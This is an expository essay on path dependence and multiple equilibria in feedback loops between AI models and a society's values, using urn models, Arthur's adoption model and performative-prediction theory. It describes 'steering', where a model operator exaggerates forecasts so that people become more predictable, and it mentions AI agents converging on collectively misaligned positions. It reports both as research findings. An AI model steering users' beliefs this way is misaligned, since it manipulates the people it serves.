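# Path dependence and multiple equilibria in human–AI value feedback

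## What does it mean for a society's values to depend on the path taken?

A process is path dependent when its long-run outcome depends on early events, or on their order, and not just on the starting conditions that people would normally expect to matter. The economic historian Douglas Puffert opens his 2008 encyclopedia article on the subject with the example of railway track. More than half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because the British engineer George Stephenson had worked with that gauge on a coal tramway near Newcastle and kept it when he built his railways. Engineers have mostly favoured broader track. If Stephenson had learned his trade on almost any other mining tramway, trains today might well use a different gauge.

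A similar question now arises about moral and political values. AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquire values from what people have written and from people's judgements of the models' answers. The same models then advise and write for millions of users. If their influence is strong enough, a society's eventual values could depend on details of the first widely used models, much as track gauge depended on a tramway.

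### One trip round the loop

Reasonable people disagree, for example, about how much adult children owe their ageing parents. On a strong-duty view, children should look after a frail parent themselves, even if their work and household suffer seriously. On a limited-duty view, they owe affection and some help, but public services or paid carers should do the daily work of care. Both views have good arguments, and no fact about the world would show that either is plainly mistaken.

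A company building a language model first trains it on a very large body of text, including family novels, advice columns and forum arguments about who should take in a grandmother. From this text, the model learns how often, and in what tone, people express each view. The company then collects ratings of the model's answers and adjusts the model towards the answers people prefer. The alignment target is whatever the company trains the model to respect or serve, such as users' preferences or a written specification of good behaviour.

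Suppose a user writes that her mother can no longer live alone and asks what to do, without saying which view of filial duty she holds. One model might first suggest ways of making room at home, while another might suggest ways of finding a care service. A model's default is what it does when the user has not asked for anything else. Most users will follow or ignore the first suggestion without thinking further about it, but a few may come to regard it as the normal thing to do. Those few write posts, advise friends and rate later answers, so their changed opinions are in the data when the company gathers text and ratings for its next model. A value feedback loop is this cycle, in which models learn values from people, influence people, and are then trained on what those people say and prefer.

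*Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same cycle in recommender systems, the software that picks videos, products or routes for users. The paper notes that only a handful of studies follow the whole cycle. Doing so would require records, for each round, of what the system recommended, how users responded and how the operator retrained the system on those responses, and the platforms that own such data rarely publish them. Most of the evidence therefore concerns single steps in the cycle.

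### Profiles, equilibria and gain

A value profile gives the share of a population, or of a model's answers, on each side of a list of value questions. In the World Values Survey (2023), an international programme of opinion surveys, 62% of respondents in China in 2018 agreed strongly that children have a duty to care for an ill parent, and another 36% agreed. In Germany in 2017 and 2018, about 48% agreed or agreed strongly, 36% disagreed and 15% took neither side. These percentages come from raw counts of respondents and are not weighted to give national estimates. Researchers can build a model's profile in much the same way, by asking it each question many times and counting the answers.

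Imagine a country in which 70% of people hold the strong-duty view. A new model arrives, people use it, and some change their minds in each direction, but the share stays at 70%. A state that reproduces itself like this is an equilibrium. A lasting 70–30 split is as much an equilibrium as a consensus. Now suppose a television drama about neglected parents raises the share to 74%, and over a few years the share falls back to 70%. An equilibrium that the system returns to after a small disturbance is an attractor.

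The same country might have another attractor at 30%, with any share above 50% moving to 70% and any share below 50% moving to 30%. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. A share of exactly 50% would also be an equilibrium, because it would reproduce itself, but any small change would send it toward 30% or 70%.

Feedback gain is the factor by which a small shift in values grows or shrinks in one cycle of the feedback loop. If a ten-point shift in opinion has shrunk to five points by the time the next model is replaced, the gain is 0.5, and after five cycles about a third of a point remains. With a gain of 1.2, a one-point shift grows to more than six points after ten cycles. This growth can't continue indefinitely, because no share can exceed 100%, so the gain varies with the state of the population. In the imaginary country, it is above 1 near the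 even split and below 1 near each attractor.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) calculates the gain for a simple case in which one AI adviser and a group of people estimate the same unknown quantity and learn from each other. The people treat the adviser's opinion as independent evidence, although it already contains their own, so they count their own views twice. The gain is the number of people times the weight the adviser gives each person times the weight each person gives the adviser. Everyone's estimate converges on the truth if the gain is at most 1, but above 1 the group becomes confident of something false. With a hundred people, the gain exceeds 1 when both weights are just over a tenth, though the paper notes that people tend to trust each voice less as a group grows. The estimated quantity also has a correct value, which the question about parents may not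 have, so the threshold applies to values only by analogy.

### What the loop does not touch

An anchor is a source of values or evidence that the loop does not influence. Someone who has nursed a father through dementia, for example, has learned things about care that did not come from a chatbot. Text written before chatbots existed is another anchor, and material circumstances can also be one. *Attitudes Towards Filial Responsibility in 11 European Countries* (Kääriäinen, Tanskanen and Danielsbacka, 2024) compared surveys from 2001 and 2017 that asked whether adult children have a duty to care for their older parents. Average agreement fell in ten countries but rose in Great Britain, from 3.29 to 3.47 on a five-point scale. The paper tentatively attributes the rise to cuts in public spending. In England, spending per head on long-term care for people over 65 fell by 31% between 2009/10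 and 2017/18, and families had to step in. If this explanation is right, material circumstances changed opinion without any influence from AI.

Anchors can be weaker than they look. A company can filter AI-written text out of its training data, or pay people to write something new. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) objects that such measures clean the data without restoring the independence of the people who produce it, since they may already have lived for years with AI advice. So a new human-written essay on filial duty may not be an anchor. Even a true anchor can fail. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, people never stop making their own measurements, but above the threshold the recycled confidence outweighs them.

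*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) presents a model in which each simulated user has a personal assistant. The assistant keeps updating its estimate of the user's values and pulls the user towards that estimate. Friends also pull on the user's values, and so does an anchor called the environment, which is the set of values that best fits current conditions. In the basic version, the environment moves independently of everyone's opinions. In an extension, it follows them at a speed that depends on how quickly institutions respond to the public. The extension seems closer to the case of elder care, where voters who expect the state to look after the old may vote for the services that make their expectation reasonable.

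### Persistence, lag, path dependence and lock-in

A society's values may hardly change for a long time for at least four different reasons, which writers on the subject often fail to distinguish.

Lasting differences between societies' values do not by themselves show that those values depend on the path taken. Ronald Inglehart and Wayne Baker, in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000), used surveys of 65 societies and found that economic development shifts values in a common direction, while a Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or Communist heritage has a lasting effect. They called cultural change "path dependent", but their data show only that differences last. The societies began in different places and went on living under different conditions, and either might be enough to keep their values apart. The European figures on filial duty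 raise the same difficulty. Between 2001 and 2017 almost every country moved in the same direction, yet the gap between the highest and lowest national averages went from 0.95 to 1.05 points. Different histories may explain that, but so may current conditions such as the law, since almost all European countries outside Scandinavia legally oblige children to support ageing parents and the Scandinavian countries do not.

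Lag is slow movement towards a single attractor. With a gain of 0.95, six tenths of a shift in opinion is still there after ten trips round the loop, and half of it after thirteen. If a trip takes a year, a pollster could watch for a decade and conclude that the change was permanent, while in fact it was dying away. Most of what Tomašev and colleagues call "value lock-in" is of this kind. In their equations, when the environment drifts at a steady speed *v*, the user's values trail behind it by a distance of

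(α + λ) / (λ*w*) × *v*,

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is the speed at which the assistant updates its picture of the user, and *w* is the strength with which the user learns from the environment. At the default settings of their simulations (0.1, 0.1 and 0.05) the user is 40 time steps behind. With no assistant the figure is 20. So the assistant doubles the delay, which could do real harm if conditions change fast. But once the environment stops moving, the assistant's picture catches up with the user, its pull falls to zero, and the population arrives at one steady state that depends only on the environment and on people's ties to one another. Every history ends there. A feedback loop between people and AI, in other words, need not have several equilibria.

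Path dependence requires that the long-run outcome vary with the history. In *Path Dependence*, Scott Page (2006) separates processes in which history affects the outcome of a given period from processes in which it affects the long-run distribution of outcomes. His example of the weaker sort comes from early Stuart England, where eligible men took turns in elected office. Who held a seat in any year depended on who had held it before, yet over time each man held it about equally often. In *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, Page (2005) points out that the stronger sort requires more than one equilibrium, and concludes that history can matter at every moment without mattering in the long run. *Modeling, Measuring, and Distinguishing Path Dependence, Outcome Dependence, and Outcome Independence* similarly distinguishes processes in which early conditions go on mattering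 from those in which only recent history does. The best-known mathematical illustration of lasting early influence is the Pólya urn, in which each ball drawn goes back with another of its colour, so that early draws shape the later odds. Having several equilibria is not enough for path dependence, because a country that starts deep inside one basin of attraction and meets only small disturbances will end at the same attractor every time.

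Lock-in is a state that ordinary later events no longer reverse, though definitions vary. Formation Research, an organisation that studies the subject, defines it in *What is lock in* as any feature of the world that stays stable for a long time, and counts the Great Wall of China as an example. Qiu and colleagues require irreversibility. The stricter definition is more useful for AI, because long stability alone could be a lag that resolves on its own.

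Lock-in and path dependence can each occur without the other. An early model might tip a country into the basin of the 70% attractor, and thirty years later a collapse in the supply of family carers might tip it out again. That would be path dependence without lock-in. If a loop has only one attractor, with a very strong pull, the society ends up stuck there whichever model it adopted early on, which is lock-in without path dependence.

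### The question in its exact form

From the same starting population, could two different first models, or two different runs of luck, lead to two lasting value profiles?

The condition about the starting population rules out comparing different countries. China and Germany, for example, already differed enormously on filial duty long before anyone trained a language model. The relevant comparison is between two possible histories of the same country, each with a different first model. In one of them, the model's raters might have come mostly from families that care for their own relatives. Even if the first model is the same, chance can affect the outcome through who adopts it early or which conversations end up in the next round of training data. The difference between the two value profiles must also outlast any lag, since otherwise one society is only taking longer to reach the same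 values.

A society's values can depend on the path taken to varying degrees. Page distinguishes early path dependence, in which early events change the odds of later ones without determining them, from the sensitivity to initial conditions found in chaotic systems. In a chaotic system with no randomness, the starting point fixes everything that follows. Under early path dependence, a first model with a strong-duty default might raise the chance from one half to two thirds that a country ends up at 70%, and that would already matter.

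When two outcomes are possible, they may be equally good, or one may be better than the other. Puffert describes both possibilities in economist W. Brian Arthur's work on competing technologies. In Arthur's basic model, users prefer different techniques and neither is best for everyone. In a variant, one technique would eventually serve everybody better, but users settle on the other. Economists still disagree about whether the QWERTY keyboard is an example of the second case. In the case of care for parents, a strong-duty society puts most of the work on relatives, chiefly women, while a limited-duty society puts more of the cost on taxpayers. Someone who thinks the two arrangements are equally defensible still has a reason to care which one a society adopts, because they place the burden on different people.

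## How can chance events decide which option wins?

Chance can lead the same society to two different futures only if some process turns small accidents into lasting differences. In the 1920s, the mathematician George Pólya described a simple process of this kind, now called the Pólya urn, partly as a model of infectious disease. Economists later used more general versions of the urn to study how buyers choose between competing technologies.

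### The Pólya urn

An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The first draw is red with probability 1/2. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the second draw is red with probability 2/3. After two reds, the probability of a third is 3/4.

The chance of three reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. Two reds and a blue can come in three orders, each with a probability of 1/12, for a total of 1/4. By symmetry, three blues and two blues with a red also have a probability of 1/4 each. So after three draws, every possible number of reds is equally likely. This holds for any number of draws. After 1,000 draws, for example, each number of reds from 0 to 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,001.

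If a thousand people each kept such an urn for a very long time, about a hundred would finish with a red share below 10%, another hundred with a share between 10% and 20%, and so on up to 100%. The standard deviation of the final share is about 0.29. All final shares are equally likely at the start, yet each urn settles on one. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the theorem that the share converges with probability one to a limit that is itself random.

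The red share settles because each new ball is a smaller part of the total. Starting from one ball of each colour, a red draw raises the red share from 50% to 67% and the chance that red ends up with the majority from one half to three quarters. In an urn with 500 balls of each colour, a red draw raises the share by only a twentieth of a percentage point. If an urn holds 100 balls, split evenly, the red share will probably settle within five percentage points of 50%. With 10,000 balls, split evenly, it will probably settle within half a point.

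The starting balls matter for the same reason. If an urn begins with *a* red balls and *b* blue ones, its long-run red share follows the Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, whose density at *x* is proportional to *x*^(*a*−1) × (1−*x*)^(*b*−1). Beta(1, 1) is the flat distribution just described. With ten balls of each colour, the long-run share follows Beta(10, 10), which has a standard deviation of about 0.11. About 63% of these urns end up with a red share between 40% and 60%, compared with 20% of urns that begin with one ball of each colour. Drawing red first raises red's chance of a long-run majority only to 59%.

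For values, the starting balls would be the opinions people held before the first AI model. People have argued about duties to parents for thousands of years, so the urn for that question would start with many balls. Chance would have more influence on new questions, such as whether it is rude to send a friend a condolence message that a chatbot wrote.

The urn also shows how hard it is to recognise chance afterwards. Red-red-blue and blue-red-red are equally likely, because the probability of a sequence of a given length depends only on how many reds it contains. As Pemantle explains, the draws therefore have exactly the statistics of a biased coin whose bias was picked at random beforehand. If an urn has settled at 70% red, its record looks just like that of a coin with a fixed 70% chance of landing red. *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records* (2023) extends the point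 to careers, proving that for any model in which success reflects fixed talent, there is a path-dependent model that predicts the same histories, and vice versa. A researcher who watches one society adopt one set of chatbots therefore can't tell from the record of adoptions alone whether chance decided the outcome. The researcher would need several runs from the same start, or other evidence about why people chose as they did.

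### Urns with other rules

In the Pólya urn, the chance that the next ball is red equals the red share. People may respond more or less strongly than this to what others have chosen. The generalised urn allows for this by making the chance of adding a red ball a function *f*(*x*) of the red share *x*. Hill, Lane and Sudderth worked out the theory for two colours in *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes* (1980). Arthur developed it for economics with the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski, and their *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure* (1987) applies it to industrial location and the technological structure of an economy.

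When the urn holds *N* balls, the next one changes the red share by (*f*(*x*) − *x*)/(*N* + 1) on average. The share therefore tends to rise where *f*(*x*) > *x* and fall where *f*(*x*) < *x*. The possible end states are the points where *f*(*x*) = *x*, which is where the graph of *f* meets the diagonal. An end state is stable, and is called an attractor, if the curve crosses the diagonal from above, so that *f*(*x*) is greater than *x* just to the left of the point and smaller just to the right. It is unstable if the curve crosses from below.

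Hill and colleagues proved that when *f* is continuous, the share always converges to a point where *f*(*x*) = *x*. If *f* never reaches 0 or 1, the share has a positive chance of ending at any such point where the slope of *f* is below 1, and no chance of ending where the slope is above 1. Like feedback gain in the loop between people and AI, the slope measures whether a one-point shift in the share changes the probability of the next choice by more or less than one point. In the Pólya urn, *f*(*x*) = *x* everywhere, so every share is an equilibrium and none attracts nearby shares.

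Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski (1991), in *Generalized Urn Schemes and Technological Dynamics*, give an example with two equally good technologies. Each newcomer knows little about either, so he asks a few earlier adopters, follows the majority among them with probability *p*, and otherwise does the opposite. If he asks three people, the chance that at least two of them chose red is 3*x*² − 2*x*³, and so

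*f*(*x*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)(3*x*² − 2*x*³).

The table gives the chance that the next adopter chooses red for two values of *p*. Below 50% the figures are the mirror image.

| Red share so far | *p* = 0.75 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 57.4% | 61.8% |
| 70% | 64.2% | 72.7% |
| 80% | 69.8% | 81.7% |
| 90% | 73.6% | 87.8% |

With *p* = 0.75, the next adopter's chance of choosing red is always nearer to 50% than the current share is. The curve crosses the diagonal once, from above, and every history ends at an even split. With *p* = 0.9, a red majority of 60%, 70% or 80% tends to grow, while one of 90% tends to shrink. The curve now crosses the diagonal three times, from below at 50%, which is unstable, and from above at about 15% and 85%, which are stable. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, puts the boundary between the two cases at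 *p* = 5/6. People's tastes are the same in both columns, which differ only in how reliably people follow the crowd.

As Franchini notes, how much chance matters then depends on the size of the starting population. If the urn begins with one ball of each colour, the early draws decide whether it ends at 15% or 85%, and both outcomes are equally likely. If it begins with 10,000 balls, 60% of them red, it will almost certainly end at 85%.

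Dosi and colleagues also point out that one colour takes the whole market only if people always follow the majority. Otherwise a minority survives, though its share approaches 0% as *p* approaches 1.

When each newcomer asks only one earlier adopter, any failure to follow, however rare, leaves 50% as the only end state, though the share can approach it extremely slowly. If one newcomer in ten does the opposite of the person they asked, then *f*(*x*) = 0.1 + 0.8*x*, and the number of adopters has to grow 32-fold for the gap between the share and 50% to halve. Pemantle mentions a more extreme case of this lag, a variant of an urn that Bernard Friedman studied in 1949, in which each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other colour. The share still tends to 50%, but the number of draws has to grow by a factor about 150 digits long for the gap to halve.

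In all these examples the two colours are equally attractive. *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2024) examines when the less attractive option can keep a majority. Suppose that when the options are level, 45% of people choose A and 55% choose B, a difference in appeal of ten percentage points. If some people care only about which option is ahead, the chance of choosing A jumps when A takes the lead. The paper proves that A can keep its majority for good if this jump is larger than the difference in appeal. With a jump of twelve points, for example, 39% of newcomers choose A when it is barely behind and 51% when it is barely ahead, which is enough for A to hold the lead.

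The paper also considers a smooth S-shaped curve that is common in social science. Because this curve has no jump, social influence has to be much stronger for the worse option to win. With a 20-point difference in appeal, the parameter for the strength of influence must be above 3, and the two stable points then lie close to 0% and 100%. At weaker settings, people still influence one another, but an early lead for the worse option disappears.

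### Arthur's adoption model

Urn models specify how people respond to the crowd but don't explain why. Arthur's adoption model gives a reason. It first appeared in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and became famous through the article *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People choose between them one after another, each when their old equipment wears out, and keep what they choose. Half are R-types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-types, who naturally prefer B. Both technologies improve with use, so each becomes more valuable to new adopters as more people adopt it. Everyone is rational and knows the current value of both options, and nobody can manipulate the choice because no firm owns either technology.

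Chance enters through the order in which people choose. Arthur imagines an observer who knows everybody's preferences and how fast the technologies improve, but doesn't know when each person's old machine will fail. To this observer, the next person to choose is as likely to be an R as an S. Arthur calls the unknown circumstances "historical small events". They need not be truly random, as long as the observer doesn't know them.

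Suppose each type values its favourite 3.75 units more than the alternative before anyone has adopted either, and each earlier adopter adds 0.5 to an option's value. If A has *d* more adopters than B, A is worth 3.75 + 0.5*d* more than B to an R-type and 0.5*d* − 3.75 more to an S-type. While *d* is from −7 to 7, each type chooses its favourite. At *d* = 8, an S-type gains 4 from A's larger following and loses 3.75 by giving up his favourite, so he chooses A, as does everyone after him. At *d* = −8, the same happens in favour of B.

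The lead therefore rises by one for each R and falls by one for each S, with equal probability, until it reaches 8 in either direction. The page *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats this as a random walk with two absorbing barriers. The walk eventually reaches one of them, and by symmetry each has a probability of one half. From a lead of *d*, the next lead is *d* + 1 or *d* − 1, and the average of their squares is *d*² + 1, so each adopter adds 1 to the expected square of the lead. The walk stops when the square of the lead is 64, so it takes 64 adopters on average. A market that locks in at the 64th adopter is split 36 to 28, so the contest would hardly look decided.

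The time until one option wins varies widely, with a standard deviation of about 52 adopters. Stronger preferences delay the result but do not prevent it. If each type's natural preference were 7.5 instead of 3.75, the critical lead would be 16 and the average wait 256 adopters. The option that most adopters naturally prefer can still lose. If 55% of arrivals are R-types, who prefer A, then A wins about five times in six and B wins about one time in six. The relative strength of the two types' preferences also affects the odds. If S-types prefer B by only 1.75, a lead of 4 is enough to win them over to A, while B still needs a lead of 8 to win over the R-types. A then wins two times in three, although the two types are equally common.

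### Four properties of increasing returns

Arthur lists four properties of this process, including unpredictability and inflexibility. It is unpredictable because someone who knows all the preferences and returns can say that one technology will take the market but not which one. It is inflexible because a small tax or subsidy eventually stops having any effect. When A leads by 8, an S-type values A only 0.25 more than B, so a small payment would bring him back to B. When A leads by 100, the payment would have to be more than 46 units. Arthur notes that a government would find it hard to keep two such options in balance, because a small subsidy to the losing side changes nothing and a large one can drive out the winner. If the government has a clear favourite, he recommends tilting the process towards it at the start.

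The process is also non-ergodic, meaning different sequences of small events lead to different market shares instead of averaging out. This makes it path dependent.

Finally, the process may be inefficient. People can keep choosing an option that is worth less than the neglected one would have been after the same amount of use. Arthur shows that this can happen even without chance events. Suppose that everybody has the same tastes, that A is worth 10 at first and gains 0.1 with each adopter, and that B is worth 8 and gains 0.5. The first person chooses A, which makes A slightly better for the second, and nobody ever tries B. After 100 adoptions A is worth 20, while B would have been worth 58. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Page credits Arthur with showing that markets choose the best technology only under certain conditions, which economists had taken to be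 a general rule. Arthur's real-world example of inefficiency is the QWERTY keyboard, though that case is disputed.

Chance alone does not produce any of these results. Arthur also considers the same two types under two other regimes, one in which an option's value does not change with use and one in which it falls, as when hydroelectric power becomes more expensive once the best dam sites are taken. In the running example, the regimes compare as follows.

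| | Constant returns | Diminishing returns | Increasing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of each earlier adopter on an option's value | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Lead of one option over the other | wanders without limit | never exceeds 8 | reaches 8, then keeps growing |
| Market share after 10,000 adopters | usually within half a point of 50% | within 0.04 points of 50% | usually above 99% or below 1% |
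| Predictable | yes | yes | no |
| Flexible | no | yes | no |
| Ergodic | yes | yes | no |
| Always efficient | yes | yes | no |

With constant returns, R-types always choose A and S-types always choose B. The lead can still become large, since it typically grows with the square root of the number of adopters, but it shrinks as a proportion of the total. With diminishing returns, both types choose an option once it is 8 behind, so the lead reverses at the barriers where rising returns would lock it in. Arrivals are equally random in all three columns, but their order matters in the long run only with rising returns.

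Arthur expected the results to hold under many changes to his assumptions. They hold for more than two technologies and for unequal numbers of the two types of adopter. In his 1989 article, he found that rational expectations can strengthen the tendency to lock in when people care about what later adopters will do, as they do with technical standards. A belief that one option will win can become self-fulfilling even if it rests on very little evidence.

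### What the models require of AI values

Arthur's adopters each choose one thing once, so adoptions are easy to count. It's less clear what counts as one adoption of a value. It might be a user accepting a chatbot's first suggestion about a frail parent, a page of AI-written advice entering the next training set, or a company training its model on another company's answers. Each of these could be counted in principle, but a value that leads by one count need not lead by the others. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) studies people's habits of handing work to AI and checking the results, which are easier to observe. The paper extends Arthur's argument from markets to norms and concludes that such habits can reinforce one another and settle into an equilibrium that is worse for the group. This extension seems reasonable where people can see what others do, but they rarely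 see what others ask a chatbot in private.

Late draws count for little in an urn because no ball ever leaves. Old text does stay on the web, but people change their minds and die, and companies withdraw old models. If one ball left for each ball that entered, late draws would count as much as early ones. With a rule like the one in the right-hand column of the majority table, chance would then eventually move the share from one stable point to the other, though this could take an extremely long time in a large population.

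The chance events may also be large. When an AI company sets a default, it reaches all the company's users at once, which in the urn model is like adding a million red balls together. An early company decision could therefore matter far more than the order in which users arrive.

Standard urns also have a fixed list of colours. Marengo and Zeppini, in *The arrival of the new*, object that real competitors keep appearing, and start from an urn by Fred Hoppe that includes a special black ball. Drawing the black ball adds a ball of a new colour. New colours arrive more and more rarely, with about seven or eight after a thousand draws and about fourteen after a million. Marengo and Zeppini then let successful new colours add more black balls, and in their simulations newer colours overtake established ones. New views about duties to parents, or new companies with different defaults, could likewise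 overturn a lead that looks secure in a model with two colours.

Returns must also keep rising. Arthur observes that if the benefits of wider use stop growing, the two technologies can share the market. In the running example, suppose an option gains nothing more from popularity after its sixth adopter. Popularity can then never be worth more than 3 units, which is less than the natural preference of 3.75, so nobody switches and the market splits evenly. If the gains stop at the twelfth adopter, lock-in is possible only when one option reaches twelve before the other reaches five. That happens about one time in ten. Otherwise, the options share the market permanently.

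A recommendation system can have the same sensitivity. Franchini describes a model by Bellina and colleagues with one user and two items. If an item's pull grows less than proportionally with past clicks, the two items end up with equal shares of clicks, and if it grows more than proportionally, the user eventually clicks on only one. Whether a value default gains steadily from each adoption depends on what keeps people and companies attached to it. A view that six in ten people already regard as normal might gain little if nine in ten came to hold it.

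The last requirement concerns anchors, people whose choices don't depend on the crowd, which these models leave out. Suppose that in a Pólya urn 5% of newcomers ignore the crowd and choose red three times in ten. The share of red then settles at 30%, whatever the early choices were. A similar result holds in the voter model, in which people repeatedly copy one another at random and eventually all agree. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) restates the known result that in a well-mixed population, even a few people on each side who never change their minds make permanent agreement impossible. The share of each opinion then keeps fluctuating, and its long-run distribution does not depend on the starting shares.

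An anchor does not always rule out path dependence, and where it does, the effect of early choices can take a long time to fade. In the urn with 5% of independent newcomers, the number of adopters has to grow about a millionfold to halve the distance to 30%. An urn with two strong attractors can keep both despite some independence. In the majority example with *p* = 0.9, both stable points survive as long as fewer than one newcomer in six chooses by the toss of a fair coin. They are much more fragile when the independent newcomers all favour the same colour. If just 4% of newcomers choose red whatever anyone else has done, the stable point with a blue majority disappears, and every history ends with red in front.

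## When does the loop between AI and society have one stable outcome, and when several?

A value feedback loop need not keep every past choice in the count, as an urn does, because each new AI model replaces the last and people can change their minds. The simplest description of such a loop uses a single number *x*, such as the share of a population that holds the strong-duty view of caring for parents. Each pass through the loop turns the current value of *x* into the next one, and the shape of the curve relating the two determines whether the society has one stable outcome or several.

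### A loop with one variable

Suppose that the next share is

*f*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*x* − 0.5))).

This curve is S-shaped. It is steepest at an even split, where a small lead can make one view look like the norm, and almost flat near 0% and 100%. The number *k* measures how strongly the next share responds to the present one. This shape could arise if a company trains its model to give the answer most users prefer, and users take the model's answer as a sign of what most people think.

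With *k* = 3, a share of 60% becomes 57%, then 56%, then 54%, and gradually approaches 50%. Every other starting share also ends there, so 50% is the only equilibrium. With *k* = 6, a share of 60% becomes 65%, then 71%, then 77%, and settles near 93%, while a share of 40% settles near 7%. An even split is still an equilibrium, but any lead for either side, however small, grows.

The feedback gain at any point is the slope of the curve there. It is greatest at 50%, where it equals *k*/4, or 0.75 when *k* = 3 and 1.5 when *k* = 6. For *k* = 6, the gain near 7% and 93% is about 0.4, which is why those two states are attractors. The loop changes from one attractor to two at *k* = 4.

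When there are two stable outcomes, the lasting effect of a first model depends on where opinion stands when the model arrives. A model that moved the strong-duty share from 49% to 51% would change the final share from 7% to 93%, while one that moved it from 75% to 85% would make no lasting difference.

### How strong an anchor has to be

Now let an anchor supply a share *a* of each update. The anchor could be people's own experience of nursing a parent, and *s* is the share of strong-duty opinion it would produce by itself. The next share is then

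(1 − *a*) × *f*(*x*) + *a* × *s*.

The anchor does not respond to *x*, so it multiplies the gain by 1 − *a* everywhere. With *k* = 6, the greatest gain is 1.5 × (1 − *a*), which is below 1 when *a* exceeds one third. In that case, there cannot be more than one equilibrium, because the loop would leave any two equilibria where they are, while a gain below 1 shrinks the distance between any two points.

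One third is enough whatever the anchor favours. An anchor that leans to one side needs less, because it only has to remove the equilibrium on the other side. For *k* = 6, these are the weights beyond which a single equilibrium remains:

| Strong-duty share that the anchor favours | Weight needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 70% | 15% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 100% | 9% |

A society can take a long time to leave an equilibrium that has just disappeared. Suppose that the anchor favours 70% and has a weight of 16%, slightly more than is needed to remove the low equilibrium, and that opinion starts at 7%. Opinion rises to 27% in five trips round the loop and then almost stops. It passes 50% only after 33 trips and then climbs quickly to 87%. If each trip took a year, this lag could look like lock-in for three decades.

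*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) uses the same S-shaped curve for groups of AI agents that tend to adopt the majority's position. The equation comes from the Ising model, which physicists use to describe how atoms in a magnet align. Some agents are stubborn and never change their position, while the others respond to the average of the whole group. Beyond a critical ratio of stubborn to ordinary agents, one of the two stable states disappears and the stubborn agents impose their view. At the strength of conformity that corresponds to *k* = 6, with all the stubborn agents on one side, this critical point is reached when they make up 9% of the whole group, as in the last row of the table.

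### The theorem on retraining

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, proved a condition for a much wider class of loops. They call a prediction performative when it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, if a bank's model predicts that a customer will default, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In their framework, a company trains a model, deploys it, collects the resulting data and trains again. A model is performatively stable, and so an equilibrium of the loop, if retraining on the data collected after its deployment produces the same model.

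Whether retraining reaches such a model depends on three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε says how far the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.
- The strong convexity γ concerns the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. It says how sharply, at the least, the loss curves upwards as the model moves away from the best one.
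- The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model change.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one performatively stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting model. Each round of retraining multiplies the current model's distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so this ratio is an upper bound on the feedback gain.

The S-shaped loop is a special case in which the company fits a single number to the observed share by minimising squared error. Then β equals γ, and the sensitivity is the steepest slope of the curve, *k*/4. The theorem's condition becomes *k* < 4, and the second attractor appears once *k* exceeds 4.

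Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias responds to forecasts. To apply this to elder care, suppose that without a model, 60% of people in the countryside and 40% in towns would look after a frail parent at home. People respond to what a model expects of them. A forecast of 50% has no effect, and raising a group's forecast by ten points raises its actual figure by three. The first model forecasts 60% and 40%, and the figures become 63% and 37%. The next model forecasts those, and the figures become 63.9% and 36.1%. The process converges to 64.3% and 35.7%, where the forecasts are exactly right.

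Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data gathered after its release never contradict it. They also point out that a stable model need not have the smallest error. In the elder-care example, a company that took its own influence into account would forecast 75% and 25%, deliberately exaggerating the difference to make people more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of improving predictions "steering," as opposed to "learning."

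### What can happen when the condition fails

Above the threshold, the theorem guarantees nothing. A loop may still have one attractor, like the anchored loop with a weight of 16%, whose gain is 1.26 at its steepest point. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that a loop may also have several stable points.

At least one equilibrium exists whenever the response is continuous. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace this result to the 1950s, when Herbert Simon asked whether a published election forecast could still come true. Simon's argument can be drawn as a square with the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side, and a diagonal where the two agree. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal.

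But society need not settle at that point. If people react against whatever a model recommends, the S-shaped curve slopes downwards. With *k* = 6, a strong-duty share of 93% then leads to 7%, and 7% leads back to 93%, so opinion swings back and forth for ever. An even split remains an equilibrium, but even the smallest departure from it grows. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can also alternate between extremes when people hardly respond to the model, if the loss is linear. Any lean in the data then makes an extreme model the best response.

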